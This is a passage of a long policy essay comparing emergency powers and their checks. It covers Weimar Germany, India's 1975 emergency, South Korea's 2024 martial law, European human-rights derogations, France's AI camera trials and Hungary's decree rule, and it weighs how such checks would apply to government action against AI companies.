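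The rule would have ended the border wall emergency before the Pentagon released the $3.6 billion in September 2019. Both houses of Congress voted against the emergency within a month of its declaration, so they would hardly have approved it, and it would have expired in mid-March.

Lee's bill would have done less about the tariffs, because it kept the old procedure for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. The exception has a decent reason, since Congress would otherwise have to hold dozens of votes a year to keep sanctions going, and one missed vote could unfreeze the assets of people under sanctions. But it covers the great majority of emergencies. Even without the exception, the result might have been the same. In April 2025 the Senate split 49 to 49 on a resolution to end the trade-deficit emergency. If senators had voted the same way on a resolution to approve the emergency, it would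 also have tied, and the vice president could have broken the tie in Trump's favour.

The gap is even wider for AI, because an expiry rule would not have covered the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic or the June 2026 order. Neither relied on a declared emergency, and the June order lasted only 18 days anyway. An expiry rule would matter most if a president used section 606 to close data centres' network links, or if Congress passed H.R. 7688, which would make some orders under the Defense Production Act depend on a declared emergency.

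Members would also have to vote while frightened. Three days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the House authorised the use of force by 420 votes to 1, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation two decades later. If Congress approved an AI emergency in the week after a serious attack, courts would defer more to the president's orders because they would have Congress's support. That makes the yearly vote the more valuable half of Lee's proposal, since by then members would know whether the orders had worked.

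Any such bill needs the signature of the president whose powers it would reduce, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto. Congress could make the bill easier to sign by having it take effect after the inauguration of January 2029. The sitting president would lose no powers, and neither party could be sure whose powers it was limiting.

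## Emergency clauses in Weimar Germany, India and South Korea

Senator Lee's proposal would make a US emergency lapse unless Congress approved it. The constitutions of Weimar Germany (1919–1933), India and South Korea contained checks of about that strength when leaders misused emergency powers. None let the leader veto the legislature's vote, as a US president can. South Korea's legislature ended an emergency within about six hours, but Germany's and India's did not.

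| | Germany (1919 constitution) | India (text in force in 1975) | South Korea (1987 constitution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious disturbance or danger to public order and security | A grave threat to security from war, external aggression or internal disturbance | War, armed conflict or a similar national emergency that calls for troops |
| Who acts | The president, with a minister's signature | The president, on the government's advice | The president, after the cabinet deliberates |
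| Legislature's check | Could annul any measure by majority vote | The emergency lapsed after two months unless both houses approved it | A majority of all members can demand its end, and the president must comply |

### Germany, 1930 to 1933

Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend seven rights: personal liberty, the privacy of the home, the secrecy of letters and calls, free expression, assembly, association and property (*The Weimar Constitution*, translation in German History in Documents and Images). He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected parliament, without delay.

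The president could also bypass the Reichstag. He appointed and dismissed the ministers who had to sign his decrees, and he could dissolve the Reichstag and call an election. The constitution barred him only from dissolving it twice for the same reason. Right-wing politicians had intended the office as a check on the legislature, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48*.

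Friedrich Ebert, the first president and a Social Democrat, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, against armed uprisings and then, during the hyperinflation of 1923, for economic measures. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, could therefore point to precedents when he used it for a budget.

In March 1930 Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning, who had no majority in the Reichstag, as chancellor. That July the Reichstag rejected Brüning's finance bill, and Hindenburg enacted its contents by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 222, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a revised version of the decree about a week later, when no parliament was sitting to annul it.

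In the September election, the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. The Reichstag could still annul decrees, but the Social Democrats, who had voted to annul the July decree, now let Brüning's decrees stand because another annulment would probably mean another dissolution and more Nazi gains. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

By September 1932 the president was dissolving the Reichstag to prevent it from annulling his decrees. He justified that month's order by citing the danger that members would demand the repeal of his latest emergency decree. They voted against the decree and the government anyway, by 512 to 42. The government treated the vote as void because the chancellor, Franz von Papen, had already delivered the dissolution order.

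Courts did little to stop this. In July 1932 Papen had used Article 48 to take over the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. When Prussia sued, Germany's constitutional court let most of the takeover stand.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again two days later. On the night of 27 February, a week before the election, someone set fire to the Reichstag building. The government blamed a Communist plot, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven rights "until further notice". Police arrested thousands of Communists and other opponents. The Reichstag was again not sitting and could not annul the decree, which remained in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945.

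The Enabling Act of March 1933 went further, letting Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. It therefore needed the majority required to amend the constitution. At least two thirds of the 647 members (432) had to be present, and two thirds of those present had to vote in favour.

The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against, while storm troopers surrounded and filled the building. All 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats were missing, most of them in custody, in hiding or abroad. If all 107 had attended and voted no, the act would still have passed, with 444 votes where it needed 430. In that case, though, the Catholic Centre Party, with about 72 votes, could have defeated it by voting no.

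With the 107 absent, the Centre could no longer block the bill by voting no, because the government would still have had about 372 of the 538 votes cast, more than two thirds. A joint walkout by the Centre and the Social Democrats would have left too few members for a valid vote, but the Nazis had prevented this with a new procedural rule that counted members absent without an excuse as present. The Centre voted yes, partly from fear and partly because Hitler had made promises to it.

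The Enabling Act's sunset clause set it to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's. The act also protected the position of the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, and the powers of the president. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, and Hitler took over the president's powers that August. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, so nobody in the Reichstag would object.

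The Enabling Act's four-year limit required the legislature to decide again whether to keep it, but by then the act had destroyed the legislature's independence. A Reichstag made up of Nazis and non-party deputies sitting as their guests renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The Allies repealed it in September 1945.

### India, 1975 to 1977

In June 1975 India was still under an emergency from its 1971 war with Pakistan. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted a second one because her own position was under threat. On 12 June a court in Allahabad found her guilty of breaking election law in 1971, cancelled her seat and barred her from office for six years. On 24 June the Supreme Court allowed her to remain prime minister during her appeal but not to vote in parliament.

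The next evening an opposition leader, Jayaprakash Narayan, told a large rally in Delhi that soldiers and police should not obey illegal orders. The government presented such appeals as a threat to security. Late that night President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation of emergency under Article 352 of the constitution, citing "internal disturbance". Gandhi told her cabinet about it the following morning, after police had begun arresting opposition leaders and officials had cut the electricity to most of Delhi's newspapers.

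The government censored the press and detained opponents without trial. The Shah Commission, which the next government appointed to investigate, counted about 35,000 people held under the main preventive-detention law and about 76,000 arrested under wartime defence rules. It found no evidence that law and order had been breaking down in June 1975. Officials also tried to meet sterilisation targets, and doctors sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of whom officials had pressured or forced.

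Both houses of parliament approved the proclamation within the two months allowed. Gandhi's Congress party had a large majority, and many members who would have spoken against the proclamation were in jail. The emergency needed no further vote to continue. Parliament then amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing whether there had been grounds for the emergency, and twice postponed the election due in early 1976.

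The detainees' remaining legal option was habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court makes the government justify holding someone. But the president had suspended the right to ask a court to enforce several constitutional rights, including the right to life and personal liberty in Article 21. The detainees argued that officials had broken the detention law itself, for example by holding people for reasons it didn't allow, and that a judge could check this without enforcing Article 21. Nine of India's high courts accepted some version of this argument.

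In April 1976 India's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, that detainees could not challenge their detention in court during the emergency. At the hearing Justice H. R. Khanna, who dissented, asked the government's lawyer what would happen if a policeman killed somebody out of personal enmity. The lawyer conceded that, on the government's argument, no court could help while the emergency lasted.

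Justice Khanna, who had dissented, was next in line to become chief justice. In January 1977 the government appointed a less senior judge from the majority instead, and Khanna resigned. During 1976 the government had also transferred sixteen high court judges to other parts of the country, some of whom had ruled for detainees. No one can know how much such pressure influenced the Supreme Court's majority, but every judge could see that ruling against the government might damage his career. The Court formally overruled the decision in 2017.

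No institution forced Gandhi to end emergency rule. On 18 January 1977 she called an election and began releasing opposition leaders. Historians still disagree about why, but she may have expected to win, wanted to restore her reputation abroad, or both. Her Congress party fell from 352 seats to 154, and she lost her own seat. The government withdrew the 1975 emergency proclamation on 21 March, as the results became clear.

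The new parliament rewrote the emergency rules in the 44th Amendment of 1978:

- "Armed rebellion" replaced "internal disturbance" as a ground for an emergency.
- The cabinet must give its advice to the president in writing.
- Each house must approve the emergency within one month, by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all members, and again every six months.
- The lower house alone can end the emergency by a simple majority. One tenth of its members can demand a special sitting for this, which must take place within 14 days.
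- The president can't suspend the enforcement of Article 21, and courts may again review the grounds for an emergency.

Some of these changes would have made little difference in 1975. Gandhi had enough votes for a two-thirds majority, and ministers who raised no serious objection the morning after would probably have approved the emergency in writing beforehand. The change to the trigger would have mattered more, because nobody could plausibly have called the protests an armed rebellion. The protection for Article 21 would have removed the government's main argument against the detainees.

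The amendment left preventive detention in place outside emergencies. Its section strengthening safeguards for detainees still isn't in force, because no government has issued the required notice. No Indian government has declared a national emergency since the amendment passed.

### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced a National Assembly that the opposition controlled and that was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. On 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television, saying that he was protecting the country from "North Korean communist forces" and "antistate forces", according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). The night went roughly as follows, with most of the times from Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*:

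- 10:23 p.m. Yoon makes the declaration.
- 10:40 p.m. The main opposition party calls an emergency session. Its leader, Lee Jae-myung, urges every member to go to the Assembly. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, joins the call to end martial law.
- 11 p.m. Martial law takes effect. Within half an hour the military announces a ban on political activity and controls on the media.
- Around midnight. More than 150 members have reached the Assembly, but many can't get into the chamber. Soldiers arrive by helicopter, and some break windows to enter the main building. Staff spray them with fire extinguishers and barricade the chamber.
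- About 1 a.m. The Assembly votes by 190 to 0 to demand an end to martial law.
- About 4:30 a.m. Yoon lifts it.

The constitution requires the president to comply once a majority of all members vote to end martial law (Library of Congress, 2024). The assembly has 300 seats, so the resolution needed 151 votes, and it received 190. Eighteen of those votes came from Yoon's party, which held 108 seats. Prosecutors later charged the party's floor leader at the time, Choo Kyung-ho, with obstructing the vote, but a court acquitted him in November 2026.

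The judges in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling* find that Yoon told the special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because the Assembly didn't yet have enough members to vote. He also phoned the head of the police six times. Police blocked the entrances. Some members climbed over fences, and others never got in. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to find the Assembly's speaker and 14 other people for possible arrest.

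The soldiers didn't carry out the order to remove the members. Officers responsible for Seoul's airspace had already delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes because nobody had cleared the flight. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded one of the units, later told the Constitutional Court that he had been ordered to drag members out and had instructed reinforcements not to cross a bridge towards the Assembly. The judges wrote that members were able to vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

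### The trials of Yoon and his officials

A first attempt to impeach Yoon failed for lack of a quorum, but the Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office by eight votes to none. The judges held that they could review a declaration of martial law even though it was a highly political decision. The US Supreme Court has not settled the equivalent question, and India's parliament tried to forbid such review in 1975.

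The Constitutional Court compared Yoon's grounds for declaring martial law with what had happened. The Assembly had brought 22 impeachment motions during his term, but only two cases were still pending when he declared martial law. The disputed budget was for 2025, and the full Assembly hadn't voted on it. If the Assembly had abused its powers, Yoon could have sent bills back or gone to court. He had called the declaration a warning to the opposition, but the judges said the law doesn't provide martial law for that purpose.

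They also found that Yoon had broken the procedure. He briefly told the prime minister and nine other cabinet members about his plan just before going on television, and gave them no real chance to discuss it. The ministers required to sign the declaration hadn't signed it.

Yoon's criminal cases have lasted much longer. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for violating ministers' right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using his guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He is also appealing a 30-year sentence on charges of sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.

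The latest major ruling came on 19 November 2026, in the case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister. The Supreme Court called the declaration "inherently unconstitutional and unlawful" but made insurrection harder to prove. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*, prosecutors must now show that a defendant foresaw the undermining of the constitutional order and was at least willing to accept it. The judges sent Han's case back for retrial because they doubted he had this intent when he proposed the cabinet meeting. They left in place the finding that he took part after the declaration, including by discussing plans to cut power and water to certain media companies.

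The new test will probably help ministers and officers more than Yoon, because the same ruling found that the troops' purpose was to seize control of the Assembly and other institutions. The Seoul High Court will rule on his insurrection appeal on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

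By early December 2026 prosecutors had indicted 75 people. Trial courts had acquitted 15 of the 56 charged with insurrection, many of them lower-ranking officials. Colonel Cho, who says he held the reinforcements back, is among those awaiting judgment. If a court convicts him, an officer given a similar order in future might conclude that disobeying halfway through would not protect him. He might then refuse at the start, or decide he has nothing to lose by carrying on.

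### Why the Korean check worked

The cabinet did little to restrain the leader in any of the three countries. Hindenburg chose the ministers who countersigned his decrees, Gandhi told hers about the emergency after it was proclaimed, and Yoon told his just before he declared martial law. India's rule that the cabinet must advise in writing at least creates evidence, but a leader who appoints the ministers can usually find some who will sign.

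The three legislatures differed in their ability to check the executive. Hindenburg's dissolutions of the Reichstag were lawful, so members who met afterwards to cancel a decree would have had no authority. Indira Gandhi didn't need to dissolve India's parliament, because she had a majority and could jail her opponents. South Korea's constitution gives the president no power to dissolve the National Assembly, so Yoon's ban on its activities was void, and any member who reached the chamber could cast a valid vote.

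The National Assembly's legal right to end martial law wasn't enough by itself. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) recounts earlier abuses of martial law, including Park Chung-hee's in 1972 and its extension by Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo in 1980. Park dissolved the Assembly, although it had a similar right at the time. In May 1980, soldiers kept members out of the Assembly building when they were due to discuss lifting martial law. Won credits the different result in 2024 to the growth of South Korean democracy.

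Her explanation is plausible, since thousands of people went to the Assembly that night and soldiers who had grown up in a democracy were reluctant to hurt them. But the margin was small. If the troops had arrived 40 minutes earlier, they might have reached the chamber before most members did. The vote would have failed if they had kept out or removed 40 of the 190, and Yoon would have had the rest of the night to make arrests. Fewer soldiers would have been in a position to hesitate if the army had used machines to guard the doors.

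Courts in all three countries found it hard to restrain a leader who still held power. India's judges ruled while Gandhi could still transfer them and choose the next chief justice. South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled four months after the Assembly had suspended Yoon, when he could no longer give orders. The court punished the abuse, which may deter another, but the Assembly had already ended the emergency with its 1 a.m. vote.

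Yoon also had no recent event to justify his declaration, whereas Germans in 1933 had seen their parliament burn. Korean politicians could see that there was no war, and the leader of Yoon's own party opposed him within minutes. If hackers had just used an AI model to cut off the water in eleven towns, as in the invented Texas case, fewer members might have rushed to vote against him, and fewer soldiers might have doubted their orders. The Korean vote is good evidence that a legislature can stop an emergency when the trigger is obviously false, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when the trigger is real and the orders are excessive.

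In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to forbid anyone to obstruct members entering the Assembly, and to bar soldiers and police from the grounds without the speaker's permission. Yoon's orders were already illegal in December 2024, so another prohibition would hardly have stopped him. The amendment may be more useful to a junior officer at the gate, who can now cite a specific rule when refusing an illegal order.

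## France, Hungary and the human-rights limits on emergencies

Korean courts judged their president under Korea's own constitution, but European governments also answer to an international court in Strasbourg. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 binds 46 states, and anyone can sue them there for breaking it. The Convention lets a state formally suspend some of its duties during an emergency, which lawyers call a derogation. France derogated after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of the six years from 2020 but never derogated.

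### What a state may suspend

Most rights in the Convention have exceptions. A government may restrict speech, assembly or privacy for public safety if a law provides for it and the restriction is proportionate. It needs a derogation only to go further, typically by detaining people without trial. Article 15 of the Convention sets the conditions for a derogation, and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, sets similar ones.

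| | European Convention, Article 15 | International Covenant, Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | War or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation | A public emergency that threatens the life of the nation and that the state has officially proclaimed |
| Necessity | Only what the situation strictly requires | The same, with no discrimination based solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin |
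| Other duties | No conflict with the state's other duties in international law | The same |
| Notice | The state tells the head of the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, and when it stops | The state tells the other parties through the UN secretary-general |
| Rights it can never suspend | Life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war); freedom from torture, from slavery and from punishment for something that wasn't a crime at the time | These, plus freedom from prison for debt, recognition as a person before the law, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion |

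A state may derogate only in a "temporary, limited and supervised manner", according to the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022). But the official who receives a state's notice of derogation can't refuse it, so the derogation takes effect without outside approval, and supervision begins only when somebody challenges it in court.

The United States has ratified the Covenant but not the European Convention, which it can't join. The Senate declared that the Covenant's rights aren't directly enforceable in American courts, and the government has never accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN. The Covenant contains no right to property, so a president wouldn't need to derogate from it to seize an AI company's model weights. The European Convention protects property, including a company's, but it already lets states take property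 in the public interest under conditions set by law. In an AI emergency, the rules on derogation would therefore protect an engineer detained by the police more than the company that employed her.

### How judges apply the test

In July 1957 the Irish government detained Gerard Lawless, whom it suspected of belonging to the Irish Republican Army, and held him for five months without trial. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on his case, *Lawless v. Ireland*, in 1961. It found that the detention was incompatible with the right to liberty, but that Ireland had validly derogated from that right. The judges defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The IRA was mostly attacking Northern Ireland, and life in Dublin went on much as usual. The Court nevertheless accepted the government's assessment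 that there was an emergency, and it noted safeguards such as a commission that could review each detention.

**A. and Others v. United Kingdom.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if he couldn't deport them, usually because they faced torture at home. He had no such power over British suspects. Britain was the only party to the Convention that derogated over al-Qaeda. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled by eight votes to one that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory. The government evidently managed the threat from British suspects without detaining them indefinitely, and couldn't explain why foreigners were different.

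The European Court agreed in February 2009. The human-rights charity EachOther explains that the detention measures failed the necessity test because they discriminated against foreign nationals. But the judges accepted that there was an emergency and declined to require that an emergency be temporary, so Britain kept its freedom to decide when the nation was in danger.

**Altan v. Turkey.** Turkey declared a state of emergency after the failed military coup of July 2016 and gave notice of a derogation the next day. In September police arrested Mehmet Altan, an economics professor and journalist, partly over remarks he had made on television the night before the coup attempt. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that the evidence didn't justify holding him. The Istanbul trial courts still refused to release him, saying the Constitutional Court had exceeded its powers. In March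 the European Court accepted that the coup attempt had created a genuine emergency, but held that the situation couldn't strictly require a detention with no adequate legal basis. Altan left prison in June.

The condition that emergency measures must be consistent with a state's other international duties rarely decides a case, but it did for Aydın Sefa Akay, a Turkish judge serving on a UN criminal tribunal. *Article 15*, the European Court of Human Rights' online guide to the case law, lists his case as one in which Turkey's measures were inconsistent with its obligations on diplomatic immunity. An official protected by another treaty therefore keeps that protection during a derogation. The same condition would matter if a government seized the computers or staff of an international AI inspectorate.

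In all of these cases the Court accepted that the emergency existed and tested the individual measure. That approach suits a prisoner whose arrest is documented and dated, but it is much less useful against an emergency that goes on too long.

### The French emergency, 2015 to 2017

On the night of 13 November 2015, Islamic State gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Within hours, President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that Parliament had passed for the war in Algeria. The law lets the government keep an emergency in force for 12 days without Parliament's approval. After that, only Parliament can extend it, and it must set an end date.

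Parliament extended it six times:

- in November 2015, for three months;
- in February 2016, for three months;
- in May 2016, for two months, to cover the European football championship and the Tour de France;
- in July 2016, for six months, a week after a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people;
- in December 2016, until July 2017, to cover the presidential election;
- in July 2017, until 1 November, to leave time for a new counter-terrorism law.

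Hours before the Nice attack, Hollande had announced that he would let the emergency end that month, so the attack is a reasonable explanation for the fourth extension. Football and elections are weaker grounds for an extension, since every large country has big public events each year.

The emergency let officials search homes without a judge's warrant and confine people to a town, and to their homes for up to 12 hours a day. The police carried out more than 4,000 searches, and the interior minister issued about 750 confinement orders. Some of these measures had little to do with Islamic State. *Domenjoud v. France*, a case listed in the European Court's guide, concerned home curfews that officials imposed on two men they suspected of joining violent protests at the Paris climate summit.

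The French emergency power closest to an AI seizure let police copy data from any device they found during a search. In February 2016 the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck it down because police could copy and keep data unrelated to any threat without a judge's permission. Parliament restored the power in July, but required a judge to approve any use of the copied data. The court based its decision on the French constitution, without waiting for a ruling from the European Court of Human Rights.

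The replacement law of October 2017 put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could set up security zones around events, close places of worship that promoted terrorism, search homes with a judge's approval, and impose individual surveillance orders, known by the French acronym MICAS. A person under a MICAS order has to stay within an area no smaller than their town and report to the police up to once a day. Under the emergency, officials could require people to report up to three times a day and stay at home overnight.

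Parliament set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them to July 2021 and made them permanent that month. The government also wanted to double the 12-month maximum for some surveillance orders, but the Conseil constitutionnel refused. In a submission to the European Commission, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group, treats the orders as an example of exceptional measures becoming normal (LDH, 2026). That is fair, although French residents do have more protection under the 2017 law than they had during the emergency. They lost the regular vote, because Parliament had to pass a new act every few months to continue the emergency and doesn't have to for the permanent law.

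### The AI cameras that were meant for the Olympics

In May 2023, the French Parliament authorised a trial of AI software that analyses live images from security cameras, with the 2024 Paris Olympics as the deadline. The software looks for a fixed list of events, such as an abandoned bag, a crowd surge, a fire or a person carrying a weapon, and alerts a human operator. The law forbids facial recognition. No emergency was in force, and France didn't derogate from its human-rights obligations.

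Opposition members challenged the law at once. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's press release *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the court upheld the AI provisions subject to binding interpretations. One requires a prefect, the state's local representative, to end an authorisation immediately when the reasons for it no longer apply.

The trial covered sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, not just the Olympics, and was due to last until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the games. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that officials found such a risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches.

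The first attempt to extend the trial failed. Parliament added an extension to a bill on transport security, but the Conseil constitutionnel struck it out on 24 April 2025, by which time the trial's legal basis had expired. The judges found that the amendment wasn't linked, even indirectly, to the original bill, according to a court submission by La Quadrature du Net (2025) on a later law. They didn't consider whether the cameras were justified.

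The government tried again with a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, which set a new end date of 31 December 2027, more than two years before those games begin. The committee rapporteur for this part of the bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, defended the date by saying that an experiment isn't meant to go on for ever. The committee rejected two amendments to cut the trial back. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), from the Socialists, would have deleted the article. *Amendement n° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), from the far-right National Rally, would have ended the trial a year earlier.

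The end date lasted a few months. In May 2026 senators voted to move it to 31 December 2030 as part of a bill on everyday crime known as RIPOST, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. The extension dropped out of the bill in the Assemblée nationale, where members then proposed amendments to restore it. The final law, adopted in July, includes the extension. On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law but struck out several other provisions, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported.

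The law also extends use of the software to buildings and public places that are permanently exposed to serious risk. The interior ministry will draw up the list, and the transport minister has mentioned the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports (Başhoruz, 2026, *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST*). Permits used to last a few weeks, but can now last three months and be renewed without limit while the threat persists. The Senate had wanted a permit for a building to last as long as the permit for the cameras, normally five years, and one amendment in the Assemblée nationale tried to restore that wording.

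Parliament planned a 22-month trial but has now allowed it to end more than seven and a half years after it began, with a gap in the middle. The evidence that the software works is thin. The Socialist senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie told the Senate that it fails on crowd movements and weapons and gives uneven results on abandoned objects. Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez called it indispensable and said it merely assists people who have to watch a wall of screens. A 2025 Senate report found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to continue the trial.

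The Senate's reasoning makes sense for a single renewal but could be used to justify any number of them. A trial that produces poor evidence never gives Parliament a reason to stop, so the sunset clause only sets the date of the next extension. Parliament could have avoided this by deciding in advance what would count as failure, for example by letting the power expire unless independent testers found that the software spotted nine abandoned bags in ten.

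According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST, quand Nuñez attaque* (2026), French police began a two-year trial of automatic number-plate readers in 2007, and a ministerial order made the system permanent in 2009. RIPOST now adds a three-year trial of algorithms that search the plate records for movements suggesting organised crime or vehicle theft. The version in the Sénat's records lets only authorised intelligence staff use the system and bars decisions based solely on an alert. But the government won't publish the decree that sets the search criteria, so drivers won't know which journeys look suspicious. Parliament will receive an evaluation in the trial's last six months and will then have to decide, as with the cameras, whether to make the system permanent.

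### Hungary's six years of decrees

In March 2020 Hungary's government, led by Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, declared a state of danger over COVID-19. Parliament, where his coalition held two thirds of the seats, then let the government rule by decree with no end date. The European Parliament condemned the law as incompatible with European values. The Hungarian parliament ended this first emergency in June, but the government declared another in November and parliament extended it into 2022.

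When the pandemic became a poor justification for emergency rule, the government turned to the war in Ukraine. On 24 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger. Orbán announced one the same day. He cited economic difficulties caused by the war, while the opposition said he wanted to avoid consulting parliament, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026). Parliament renewed the emergency repeatedly for four years.

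The decrees went well beyond hospitals and refugees. In April 2020 the government turned part of Göd, an opposition-run town with a large Samsung battery factory, into a special economic zone. This moved the factory's local taxes to a county that Orbán's party controlled. In June 2022 the government used the war emergency to impose windfall taxes on banks, energy companies and airlines. It issued more than 170 decrees on the basis of the war, according to Hungarian media cited in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

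Ten European states notified derogations under Article 15 of the Convention over COVID-19. Hungary did not, and it wasn't clear that it needed to. The Convention protects people from certain kinds of treatment, but it largely doesn't regulate whether a parliament or a cabinet writes a country's tax law. A decree that moves a town's revenue to a politically friendly county is an abuse of emergency power, but it doesn't detain or silence anybody. Article 15 therefore did little to limit rule by decree.

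Hungary's emergency ended on 14 May 2026, after Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in the 12 April election, but most of the emergency decrees remained in effect. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Magyar first wanted a last extension to the end of May to allow for legal corrections. Instead, on 9 May parliament passed a law that turned the decrees into permanent legislation. This had a practical purpose, since cancelling more than 170 decrees overnight would have left taxes and contracts without a legal basis. How much of Orbán's emergency survives will become clear only as the new parliament reviews the measures and decides which to repeal.

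Hungary also has an older emergency, a "state of crisis caused by mass migration" that has been in force since 2016. Magyar's government has extended it until 31 December 2026 although the conditions that could justify it are absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). Magyar had just campaigned against rule by decree, but he kept this emergency, which was less unpopular than the other. In November the European Commission credited Hungary with ending the other emergency and joining the EU's prosecution service, but still had concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

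### EU law on AI in an emergency

The European Union has rules for AI and for crises that are separate from the Convention. The AI Act of 2024 sets safety and transparency duties for AI systems according to their risk. It has no general emergency clause, but three parts of it would matter in a crisis.

The first is an exemption from the act for systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. Because the use must be exclusive, the act applies if an intelligence service passes its system to the ordinary police.

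Secondly, officials can act first and ask permission afterwards in an emergency. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to assess those systems before use. In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may use a system without this assessment if they request authorisation during or after the use without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in a few serious cases such as a terrorist threat. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start at once if they request approval within 24 hours. France's AI cameras fall outside this ban because they don't identify people.

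Discarding the results is a better remedy than most emergency laws offer, but it works best for data. If police used facial recognition to find and arrest a man and a judge refused permission the next day, they could delete the match but would still know where he lived.

The third part doesn't require an emergency. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power is the European counterpart to the US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commission can first evaluate the model and invite the developer to a structured discussion, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This process is closer than the US order to the statutory process Anthropic asked for in June 2026, but it is probably too slow for a weekend in which hackers are attacking water systems.

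For shortages, the EU has the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a response to the border closures and export bans of 2020. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time without a vote in the European Parliament. The Commission may then ask companies for information and ask them to prioritise orders for crisis-relevant goods and services. A company can decline if it explains why. This is much weaker than the American Defense Production Act, under which a company that wilfully refuses a priority-rated order risks prosecution.

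It is weaker still for AI, because the act excludes semiconductors. Those fall under the EU Chips Act of 2023, which allows compulsory priority orders in a chip crisis, but mainly for factories that accepted this duty in return for special status or public money. Few of the most advanced AI chips come from such factories. If Europe ran short of computing power during a crisis, Brussels could ask a cloud company for help but would have little power to compel it. Most of the power to requisition a data centre in Europe lies with national governments, under their own emergency laws.

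### What the treaties stopped, and when

The European Court's judgments usually arrive years after the measure has ended.

| Case | Restriction began | European Court ruled | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawless v. Ireland | July 1957 | July 1961 | 4 years | Ireland won |
| A. and Others v. United Kingdom | December 2001 | February 2009 | Over 7 years | The detainees won |
| Pagerie v. France (13 months' confinement to a town) | November 2015 | January 2023 | Over 7 years | France won |
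| Altan v. Turkey | September 2016 | March 2018 | 18 months | Altan won |
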